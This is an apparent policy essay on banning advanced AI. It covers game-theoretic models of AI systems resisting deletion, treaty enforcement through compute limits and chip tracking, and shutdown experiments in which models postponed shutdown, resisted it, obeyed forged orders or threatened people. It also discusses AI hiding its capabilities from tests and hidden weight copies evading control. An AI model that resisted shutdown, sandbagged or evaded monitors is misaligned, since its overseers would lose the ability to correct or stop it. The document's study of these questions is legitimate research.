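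Preservation also has a weakness as a deterrent. The calculation assumes that an AI which resists and fails gets nothing. If its weights are safe whatever it does, it loses nothing by failing, and any chance of success again makes resistance worthwhile. Suppose complying is worth 1500 and a failed attempt still leaves the AI with 500. The threshold then falls from 30 per cent to about 22 per cent, because the AI risks only 1000 by trying. To deter resistance, a government would have to keep the weights of systems that complied and destroy those of systems that fought. An unconditional promise of preservation could still satisfy a system that only wanted not to disappear, because it would gain little more by winning.

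### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

When a war would hurt both sides, they can usually find a deal that both prefer. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the bargaining model of war, which political scientists developed to explain why states sometimes fight anyway. If two sides have equal chances of winning a pot worth 1, and a war would destroy 20 per cent of it, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. Any peaceful split that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both, so if they fight, something must have prevented a deal.

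One obstacle to a deal is disagreement about who would win. If humans and AI each think they have a 70 per cent chance, each expects 0.56 from fighting, and no split of a pot worth 1 can give both that much. Goldstein expects such disagreement to be common because test scores don't translate into chances of victory, developers don't fully understand how their systems work, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Some people may also assume that AI will always be docile and put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent.

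Goldstein doesn't discuss a national ban, but his account suggests that announcing one might remove any doubt about what the government wanted but not about whether it could find every copy of an AI system. The second doubt matters more for predicting who would win. The government would have a reason to exaggerate its ability to detect copies, and an AI system would have a reason to hide what it could do. Trial inspections before the law took effect might help by showing both sides how well enforcement worked.

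A deal that both sides want can also fail because one of them can't be trusted to keep it later. Shifts in power cause many of these commitment problems. Suppose humans and an AI bargain over a pot worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If humans fight now, they have an 80 per cent chance of winning both pots, but war destroys 20 per cent of the value, so fighting is worth 1.28 to them. By next year the AI will be stronger and humans would have only a 30 per cent chance of winning, so the AI could offer them as little as 0.24. Even if the AI gave them all of this year's pot, they would end up with only 1.24. They therefore do better by fighting now, unless the AI can make a binding promise to offer more next year.

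In this example humans have the motive for a preventive war, because AI is getting stronger. An announced ban on running AI systems would give that motive to the systems instead. Each would face losing all its power, perhaps on a date set in the law, and its best chance to resist would be before then. A long notice period would give it more time to act. Goldstein also observes that a deal over an off-switch is especially hard to reach, because accepting the switch weakens an AI and leaves it less able to defend the rest of the deal. A general shutdown order is the extreme case, because it would leave the AI with no power at all.

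A ban on frontier development would have nearly the opposite effect, because it would take nothing from the systems already running and would stop new ones from upsetting the balance. Goldstein recommends limiting the growth of AI capabilities and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. The British draft includes a similar measure, a separate offence of automated AI research. Goldstein's account supports that kind of ban but gives reasons to worry about an order to delete systems already in use.

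Commitment problems also arise when neither side knows where the other will stop. States at war have often respected limits such as rivers, coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, partly because each side had something of the same kind to protect. AI systems may have no territory or civilians, and the data centers that run them may be inside human cities. A ban could set a clear limit if it stopped new training but left finished models running. Such a limit would be hard to find in a law that required every copy to be deleted.

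### When AI no longer needs people

Trade gives an AI system a reason to leave people in peace only if people have something it needs. Salib and Goldstein think trade could last even if AI became better than humans at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour may hire an accountant to do her taxes for $300 even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI system short of chips might pay people for work that would otherwise use computing time. But if it were short of energy, it might prefer not to share it, because people need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that their remedy would fail in that case.

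In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) calculates how much an AI must need humans to gain from cooperating with them. The model divides one unit of resources between humans and an AI that doesn't care about them. The AI's independence, θ (theta), is the fraction of its productivity it would keep without human help. If it took all the resources and worked alone, its output would be proportional to θ. If it gave humans a share *x* and kept their help, its output would be proportional to 1 − *x*. It therefore gains from cooperation only if *x* is less than 1 − θ.

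Humans, for their part, need a large enough share to be as well off as they were before AI. Mohseni calls this share x_h. In his formula it equals 1/*s*, where *s* measures how much more productive AI has made the resources in human hands. There is also a minimum share, x̄, that keeps human labour and institutions going well enough to be useful to the AI. A deal that leaves both sides better off is possible only if

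θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive (*s* = 4), so x_h = 0.25, and suppose x̄ = 0.1. The larger of the two shares is 0.25, so the limit on independence is 0.75. An AI with an independence of 0.6 could give humans up to 0.4 of the resources and still gain from working with them. At 0.8 it would give up less than 0.2, too little to restore what people had before.

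Humans may be worse off even below the limit, because the AI might bargain better than they do. In the same example, an AI with all the bargaining power might give humans only the 0.1 it needed to keep them working. Mohseni's formula would then put their payoff at about 0.33, compared with 0.63 before AI. They might still accept the deal if refusing would leave them with less.

People also have leverage from the damage they could do if bargaining failed, including by banning AI. Mohseni measures this damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. Suppose the AI's independence is 0.8 and a ban would do damage equal to a tenth of its potential output. The most the AI would give humans rises from 0.2 to 0.3, which covers the 0.25 they need. If the AI then becomes ten times as capable but a ban does the same absolute damage, that damage is only a hundredth of its potential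 output. The most it would give falls to 0.21, which leaves humans worse off than before AI. The law might still allow a ban long after the threat of one had stopped mattering.

The threat would not weaken if enforcement kept pace with the AI. A government that could switch off a third of the AI's chips would remove roughly a third of its output, however capable it became. Under a national ban, the threat depends on how much of the AI's computing the country can reach, which is less if the chips are in countries that refuse to cooperate. Mohseni assumes, without deriving either trend, that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable and that human threats will become relatively less damaging. He allows that new kinds of work for people might keep appearing.

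His main reply to Salib and Goldstein is that contract and property rights protect people only while the AI gains more from trade than from breaking the rules. Once people have no leverage, someone else has to enforce the contracts. If another AI does it, people depend on whether that AI cares about them. He therefore regards trade as a way to gain time for alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals compatible with human ones.

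In the model, a ban could also follow from distrust. Humans can stop at the present generation of AI and keep the present deal, or allow a more capable generation and bargain again from a weaker position. They stop if they expect the new deal to be worse for them, even when both sides could have gained from going on. In one worked example, this wasteful outcome occurs in 65 per cent of the combinations of independence and bargaining power that Mohseni tried when the AI cares nothing for humans, and in 86 per cent when it gives human welfare a weight of 0.8 out of 1. The second figure is higher because the present deal is already so good that people don't want to risk it. Both percentages depend on the numbers he chose and are not forecasts.

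He also warns against a rule that halts AI development once a system becomes too capable. Under such a rule, a capable system gains by pretending to be weak, even a well-intentioned one, if it values being allowed to continue. Suppose continuing is worth 3000 to a system and tests catch 60 per cent of pretenders. The system gains by pretending if the disadvantages of doing so amount to less than 1200, which is 40 per cent of 3000. The British draft runs this risk because ministers could issue emergency directions when a dangerous skill approached a certain level. A compute threshold would be harder for the system to defeat, since officials can count chips and measure electricity use without relying on the system to show its abilities.

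### How much depends on the assumptions

Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player, on the grounds that millions of copies with identical goals might act together. But a ban would also affect systems from rival developers, with different goals and different chances of surviving it. A system that the law exempted might gain when its competitors disappeared. Goldstein suggests making AI systems varied to make cooperation harder, and compares them to a mob that one man with six bullets can hold off unless its members coordinate. A copy acting alone would be much less likely to succeed than the united player in the table.

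A model also gains by resisting a ban only if its goals are stable and extend into the future. A system whose only goal is to finish today's task loses nothing from a ban that starts next month. A system whose goals change with each new instruction has no lasting goal to protect, although an operator could give it one. Experiments can show how current models behave when told to stop, but the results may not apply to systems trained differently.

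The advantage to the attacker matters most. Suppose the payoff from a one-sided attack is 2500 instead of 5000, perhaps because defences are good, and the other payoffs stay the same. If the AI expects humans to hold back, it now prefers peace, which is worth 3000. If it expects them to attack, it still prefers to fight, because fighting is worth 1000 and holding back is worth 0. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace if it trusts the other to hold back. With these payoffs, the AI does better by holding back if it thinks humans are more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Peace could therefore hold if humans credibly promised to leave existing systems running, but not if they ordered those systems deleted.

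War might also be worse for the AI than surrender. Suppose each side loses 1000 if both attack, and a one-sided attack again gains the attacker 5000. The AI then does best by attacking if humans will give way, and by giving way if they won't. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A government that has publicly bound itself to a ban may win, because the AI knows the government won't back down. This works only if some outcome is worse for the AI than deletion. An AI that wanted to preserve forests, for instance, might accept deletion if a war would burn them down.

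Salib and Goldstein mention the assurance game and chicken but build their argument on the prisoner's dilemma, partly because it is the hardest to escape. Using the hardest case is a sensible way to test a remedy but a poor guide to how likely conflict is, since that answer depends largely on which game is chosen.

They also limit the model to systems of moderate power. A weak system can't enter a real contest because people can reliably switch it off, and an overwhelmingly strong one might have no need to bargain. They class today's systems as weak, using GPT-4, a 2023 model, as their example. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 suggest that newer systems are harder to classify, although breaking into a company's network is much easier than surviving a determined government effort to remove every copy.

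A ban passed while systems are still weak would avoid the conflict, because the AI player in the table would not exist. If the law also removed current models, they might in theory gain by trying to survive, but people could switch them off. This protection would end with the ban. Chips and training methods could keep improving for permitted uses, and if the law lapsed after ten years, developers might be able to build moderately powerful systems very quickly.

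## Theory: whether a ban can be enforced and last

A ban passed while AI systems are weak protects people only as long as it holds. It is stable if companies and governments keep obeying it because breaking it would be detected, punished or pointless. A laboratory has little reason to start a forbidden training run if inspectors would notice within days and stop it, if its directors would go to prison, or if nobody could legally buy the result.

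Suppose a company gains 100 from a secret training run if it gets away with it and loses 400 if inspectors catch it. The company expects to gain from cheating only if the chance of detection is below 20 per cent. A government usually has less to fear, since no court can dissolve it. If it would also gain 100 but lose only 50, it expects to gain from cheating unless the chance of detection is above about 67 per cent. An agreement between states therefore needs much better detection than a domestic law. Both calculations assume that somebody could still impose the penalty afterwards, which might not be true if the violator had built a superintelligence.

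### Enforcing a ban on training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that shows in detail how enforcement might work. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that considers a halt the only acceptable response to the risk of human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The researchers call many of their numbers best guesses.

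The draft counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform during training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports code and data first; US and Chinese inspectors must approve; only listed methods allowed |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

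The prohibited level is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the prohibited level, all of which people could go on using.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A numerical limit, such as one on compute, also suits courts. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a lawyer points out that a law against whatever might cause extinction cannot take effect until it is too late. Nuclear agreements use measurable quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The lawyer expects companies to find ways around a simple compute limit and to treat fines as a business expense. The prison terms in both September bills partly address the worry about fines. The lawyer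 would rather prohibit specific abilities, such as autonomous replication, but Mohseni warns that a capable system might hide its abilities during testing.

To enforce the limits, governments have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities and submit a register of locations, chip types and serial numbers, which it would update at least every 90 days. The H100 is an Nvidia data center chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. If they run efficiently, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Fifty unregistered clusters of that size could do the two-year job in about two weeks if their owners found a way to divide it without losing efficiency. The draft therefore also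 restricts research into distributed training, the set of techniques for dividing a training job among clusters.

Large sites are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to map the growth of an AI data center in the United Arab Emirates, according to the online magazine Persuasion. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with around 10,000 H100 chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Police looking for small clusters would rely more on sales records and informants.

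Newly made chips are easier to follow because their production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a type of machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data center. However, no government has authority over all three companies, so a country that banned AI on its own would need other governments' help to track the chips.

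Inspectors then have to tell forbidden work from permitted work. With the methods of 2025, training models requires chips to exchange data much faster than running them does, so slow cables could let a data center run existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors could also measure power and network traffic, or rerun a sample of jobs to check that the owner had described them honestly. Chips that can securely report on their own use may take two to five years to develop. If no method gives enough assurance, the draft requires owners to switch their chips off. This would in effect turn a ban on training into a ban on running models, which is the kind of ban most likely to provoke resistance.

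The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and offer asylum to whistle-blowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. A government might be able to track a group that small, but it would be watching people for what they know rather than for anything they have done.

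*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that many of these methods would also work under a national law. A country could register its own chips and inspect its own data centers without anyone's permission, but it could not send inspectors abroad.

### Fifteen ways to lose control

Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, has also studied what would make it unworkable. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the power to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He defines a "catastrophically dangerous" model as one that could, as it is or after modification, cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to build another model that could.

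| Group | What goes wrong | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments cannot find existing chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Governments cannot track newly made chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips | Possible |
| Thresholds | Developers train large models across many small sites | Difficult |
| Thresholds | Better methods keep reducing the compute needed | Almost impossible |
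| Thresholds | New kinds of AI, or running models for longer, make training limits ineffective | Almost impossible |
| Thresholds | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Someone publishes or steals its weights | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | An AI able to survive without human help gets loose | Almost impossible |
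| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or the public wants more of it | Difficult |
| Politics | AI companies become too influential | Possible |
| Politics | States refuse international inspection | Possible |
| Politics | Nobody will punish violations | Possible |
| Politics | AI development or world power spreads to more countries, or the US and China go to war | Difficult |

The five that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or files that people can copy. A government can close a data center or reopen talks with a rival, but it cannot take back a better training method once researchers know it.

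A reversible failure can lead to an irreversible one. In Barnett's table of how the pathways affect one another, eight of the 14 other pathways can directly cause someone to train a dangerous model. For example, if states refused inspections for three years and then allowed them, one of those states might already have trained such a model before the inspectors arrived.

The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and he attaches no dates or probabilities to them. He also says that nobody can recognise a point of no return in advance, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early. A critic could object that this argument would justify restrictions at almost any time, since the danger point might always be close. The objection is weaker against his immediate proposals, which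 include tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them and making companies report what their models can do. These would cost much less than a ban and would be useful even to a government that never wanted one.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Barnett calls verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves intermediate versions. A government could destroy every copy it knew about and still be unable to convince a rival that it hadn't kept one. Tamper-proof logs would help, but someone might still extract the weights by measuring signals that leak from the hardware. This would be easiest for the developer, which has the chips.

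The destruction orders in the September bills have the same weakness. A court could punish a company that kept a copy, but officials could never certify that every copy had been destroyed.

A hidden copy of a frontier model matters because a few chips can run it, even though training it may have taken 10,000 to 100,000 by Barnett's estimate. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, so a thief might be able to run a stolen model without having to register any hardware. To prevent this, officials would have to register and inspect much smaller clusters, many of them in offices and universities. The owner of a training cluster could run thousands of copies at once. If the model were good at AI research, those copies might find better training methods without any forbidden training run.

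Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous models instead of trying to contain them afterwards. He is even less hopeful about an AI that could copy itself to new servers and adapt to shutdown attempts. He doubts that the nuclear pulses and internet shutdowns in Vermeer's study would be sure to stop it.

### How a compute threshold wears away

A compute threshold works only while a dangerous model needs more compute than the law allows. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

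Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times the permitted compute today. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, it will need 33 times the limit after one year, 11 times after two, 3.7 times after three and 1.2 times after four. If *g* is the yearly gain, the gap closes after

ln 100 / ln *g* years,

which is about 4.2 years for a gain of 3 and 1.1 years for a gain of 60. Nobody knows the real starting gap, so the factor of 100 is only an illustration.

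Regulators could respond by lowering the limit. Each tenfold cut would gain them about 2.1 years at the slower rate and about seven months at the faster one, but would also put more ordinary research under the ban. They could also slow the improvement by restricting research. If that reduced the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, a hundredfold gap would last more than 11 years. This calculation is the main argument for restricting research as well as chips.

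The limit on unregistered clusters has the same problem. With a threefold gain each year, one H100 could do after two and a half years what 16 can do today. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design on which current language models depend, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2. That was roughly two years' progress at once, and a similar discovery during a ban could leave regulators little time to react. Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* illustrates the long-run trend with OpenAI's GPT-2. The model may have cost about $43,000 to train, and an equivalent now costs about $73. Chips also became cheaper to use over that period, so the comparison overstates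 the gains from better methods.

Growth in the supply of chips can shorten an agreement's life even if methods don't improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development and pay to monitor each other. They can keep cooperating while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. But as they acquire more chips, a country that cheats can more quickly reach the frontier at which development was frozen, so the other has less time to respond. In one example, they can sustain cooperation until month 18.9. This extends to month 25.5 if each also does safety research that the other can verify, and to month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. These dates depend on the numbers in the example, but the model gives governments a reason to limit chip production during a pause, which the MIRI draft would let them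 do.

### The case against a ban by one country

Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by both the United States and China, without global enforcement, might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. The main objection to a national ban is that competitors would catch up this soon, and these estimates come from supporters of a halt.

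Six months may be too pessimistic. In Gan's model, the country behind advances partly by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes, so a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than the original gap suggests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also mentions that the United States might not need international cooperation if strict export controls on chips and very strong security for model weights preserved its lead. But a ban could encourage American researchers to take jobs abroad, taking their knowledge with them.

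Critics fear displacement, in which a banned activity moves to another country or out of sight. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, opposed the Sanders–Casar bill when its sponsors announced it, arguing that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, had earlier written an article against banning superintelligence, which ITIF (2025) summarised as arguing that countries that restrict inquiry fall behind and that the United States should rely on audits and incident monitoring. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* also argues that a ban would be "unilateral disarmament" and would drive research underground or to less trustworthy governments.

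The danger of falling behind depends on whether the first country to build superintelligence could control it. If it could, a rival's victory would be a disaster for everyone else, and stopping alone would be reckless. If nobody could control it, winning the race would be no better than losing, and a national ban would at least prevent the country's own companies from causing a catastrophe, though not foreign ones. Much of the argument between Castro and the supporters of a ban is about whether such control is possible.

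Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* responds to a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause such training for six months. It argues that the US government lacks the staff and technology to check compliance, so companies would have to certify their own. Without a whistle-blower, it says, violations would be almost impossible to detect, because data and computing power are readily available and have countless lawful uses. It also predicts that when a pause ran out, people would disagree about whether to extend it, and companies would be unable to plan.

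The objection about detection is much stronger for small projects than for large ones. Many people can get some computing power, but very few can get 10,000 chips and the electricity to run them. But as training becomes more efficient, dangerous projects will need less computing power and become more like the small ones Brookings had in mind.

A ban in the United States would also end up in court. Brookings saw a good but untested argument that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives a company the right to train a model on data it has lawfully obtained. It also found no government body with clear authority to impose a pause. An Act of Congress could fix most of the lack of authority but not the First Amendment problem. Limits on publishing research would probably be harder to defend than limits on chips. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret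 from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court might have ruled on whether this is constitutional after the government tried in 1979 to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. Scher and colleagues note that the Constitution would let the government take privately owned chips for public use if it paid compensation. Their plan would usually leave chips with their owners and control only how the owners used them.

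### The case for acting first

Supporters answer that a ban can be much narrower than its critics suppose. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that most people would hardly notice a ban, because ChatGPT would stay online but change less often, and medical AI could continue under supervision. Even a ban this narrow would not address Castro's complaint about losing benefits that only more capable models could bring.

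They also think most researchers would obey. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, concedes that an underground network might share new methods, but estimates that making publication illegal would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all corporations. It leaves the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. The percentage is a guess. An underground group could hardly hide a frontier training run, but it could run published weights and work on better algorithms with ordinary computers. The threat of prison would therefore be better at enforcing a limit on large training runs than a limit on research into algorithms.

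A national law might also make a treaty easier to reach. It would give officials practice at registering chips and defining offences, and show other governments that the country was serious. According to openparliament.ca, Connor Leahy, who campaigns with ControlAI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that government could act on superintelligence now, and wanted the risks raised nationally and internationally. But a country that has already banned AI has less to offer in exchange when it asks others to do the same.

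Leahy and Alfour accept part of this objection. They oppose a US-only ban on new data centers, the kind Sanders proposed in March. They argue that companies could build abroad, use the data centers they already have, or spend the money on better algorithms, and that the country would lose military and economic strength. Like Castro, they call this unilateral disarmament. They still think it is good for a country to ban superintelligence on its own, because a system that nobody can control threatens the government of the country that builds it. For chips and existing models, they recommend agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined, so that no country has to stop first.

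Leahy and Alfour's position depends on separating superintelligence from the useful technology that leads to it. This is difficult because ControlAI's own British draft includes hacking among the precursor skills, and Leahy and Alfour cite the hacking skills of a current model, Claude Mythos, as an example of strategic technology that the United States should not give up alone. A unilateral ban on superintelligence drafted like the British one could therefore make a country give up some of the advantages they want it to keep.

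### When states might fight over a ban

A government that believed superintelligence would threaten everyone might also want to stop other countries from building it. The MIRI draft treaty lets members act against any country, member or not, on credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. They would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage the country's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. The draft cites Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Scher and colleagues say such precedents show that these actions are politically possible, but not that they would work against a superintelligence project.

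The threat of sabotage is supposed to make an attack unnecessary. If a government expects to lose its data centers as soon as it starts a forbidden run, it gains nothing by starting. For this to work, its rivals have to detect the run in time and be willing to risk a war. Members of the treaty would promise not to retaliate for a proportionate strike, but a country outside it would not have promised this and might have nuclear weapons.

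Strikes would also be useful mainly before a dangerous model existed, because afterwards the country could have copies of the weights anywhere. A government considering an attack would therefore have a reason to strike early, when its evidence was weakest. The chip register would add to the problem by showing rivals exactly where to aim. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, since concentrated chips are easier to disable, but a government that distrusted its rivals might hide some chips for the same reason.

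The commitment problem makes a peaceful deal hard to reach. Suppose a government values its independence at 100 and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of keeping it if a rival builds superintelligence. Waiting is then worth 50. If a strike would raise the chance to 90 per cent but cause the government losses of 20, striking is worth 70, so the government strikes. The rival could prevent this by promising never to use superintelligence against the government, if the promise raised the government's estimate above 70 per cent. But nobody could make the rival keep its word once it had an overwhelming advantage.

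A promise not to build superintelligence is easier to trust because other countries can check it while they still have the power to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if one country suddenly breaks the promise, the other can resume its own work at once, provided monitoring is almost immediate. The cheating country would gain a decisive lead only if it could finish building superintelligence within perhaps a few hours. This argument assumes that both sides have kept the chips and staff they would need to restart. A treaty that dismantled them would remove this protection, but it would also slow cheating, because a country would first have to rebuild.

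The draft would still let members leave with 12 months' notice, during which they must give up their large clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger arrangements, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. A government would probably find these hard to accept unless it feared superintelligence more than it feared its rival.

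A national ban gives rivals less reason to attack the country that adopts it, if they believe the ban is real. Without foreign inspectors, they might suspect that the law covered only private companies while a secret military project continued. The country might also become more willing to attack others, because it would have given up the option of developing the technology first.

### What a treaty could fix

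Foreign competition defeats a national ban if the aim is to prevent superintelligence anywhere. It is a weaker objection if the aim is only to stop the country's own companies from building something dangerous at home. A treaty would largely solve this problem if every country with enough chips joined, or if the members could stop those that refused. But unlike a national law, a treaty requires rivals to let inspectors into sensitive sites, possibly including military ones. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, but he thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept them for AI.

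The constitutional objection could defeat either kind of ban in the United States, because a treaty doesn't free Congress from the First Amendment. It would not defeat the British bill, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Either kind of ban would mean losing benefits, and a treaty would make them harder to replace, because no country outside it would be developing better models to sell. Whether the benefits are worth giving up depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

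More efficient training would eventually defeat both a national ban and a treaty unless governments also slowed the research. A treaty has a better chance of slowing it, since researchers would have fewer countries to move to. Neither would offer much protection if someone had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model that could run on a few chips.

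## Experiments: whether AI models resist being shut down

Researchers have tested whether AI models resist being shut down by interrupting them mid-task, telling them that a replacement was coming, and giving them work that would lead to another model's deletion. Some models kept working, threatened people, or copied files to save another model. In the newest tests, though, the leading commercial models nearly always stop when they can check that the order is genuine.

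No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model obeys a law against running it. The orders in these studies come from a user, a manager or a program, and a model might treat a legal order differently.

### Interrupting a model at work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents working on software, cut each one short, added an order to stop, and gave the result to a model as if the work were its own. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the order's digital signature. Agents need such a check because they read a great deal of text from strangers, any of whom could hide a false order in a file. The recordings came from two standard sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and AI. Seven models each received six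 differently worded orders at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 trials.

The models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. A failure means that the model postponed the shutdown, refused it or simply went on with the task. Terminal-Bench produced the widest differences:

| Model | Failed to stop when it could check the order | Failed to stop when it could not | Obeyed a false order hidden in a file |
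|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23 per cent of the orders to stop that it could not verify, but almost none of the 3,000 that it could. It also ignored all but one of the false orders, so doubt about who sent them probably explains much of its behaviour. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when ordered to, but it also obeyed most of the false orders. If officials enforced a ban by sending plain text notices to AI agents, some models would often ignore them, and a criminal could stop others by sending a false notice.

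Signing the shutdown order does not prevent every failure. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures, or roughly 180 cases in 21,000 trials, came after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine. The stated reason was often that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi, for example, confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a completed repair. In about a fifth of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which looks more like a mistake.

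Whether models stopped also depended on the wording of the order. With the signature check available, they were most likely to stop when the order stated that the requesting team had cancelled the task. On SWE-chat they failed to stop in 0.3 per cent of those trials, compared with 2.7 per cent when the order was only to stop now. Warning models that the budget was nearly used up sometimes backfired, and Kimi responded to one such warning by hurrying to apply its repair.

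A small failure rate can still matter when a ban stops many agents at once. If a company were running a million sessions when the law took effect and 0.3 per cent of them ignored the order, 3,000 would carry on. The company's engineers could then end those sessions without relying on the model to comply. Biyani and colleagues did not test whether a model would try to prevent that. They blocked the models' proposed commands and recorded only the response to a single order. As they acknowledge, a model that persuaded its operator never to give the order would get a perfect score.

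### A shutdown notice between maths problems

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that works to keep AI under human control, gave 13 models a chance to interfere with their own shutdown. Each model worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a notice told the model that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

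These 2025 rates fell when the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown. GPT-5's rate fell to 0 per cent and o3's to 2 per cent, but Grok 4's fell only to 72 per cent. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task. It fell to 2 per cent when the instruction ranked shutdown above everything else. In February 2026, Palisade Research published a similar demonstration with a robot, in which explicit instructions again reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not end it.

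Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the instructions did not make clear which one took priority. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions. The team counted Gemini as compliant only if it triggered the shutdown immediately, a stricter measure than Palisade's.

| Condition | Complied at once |
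|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

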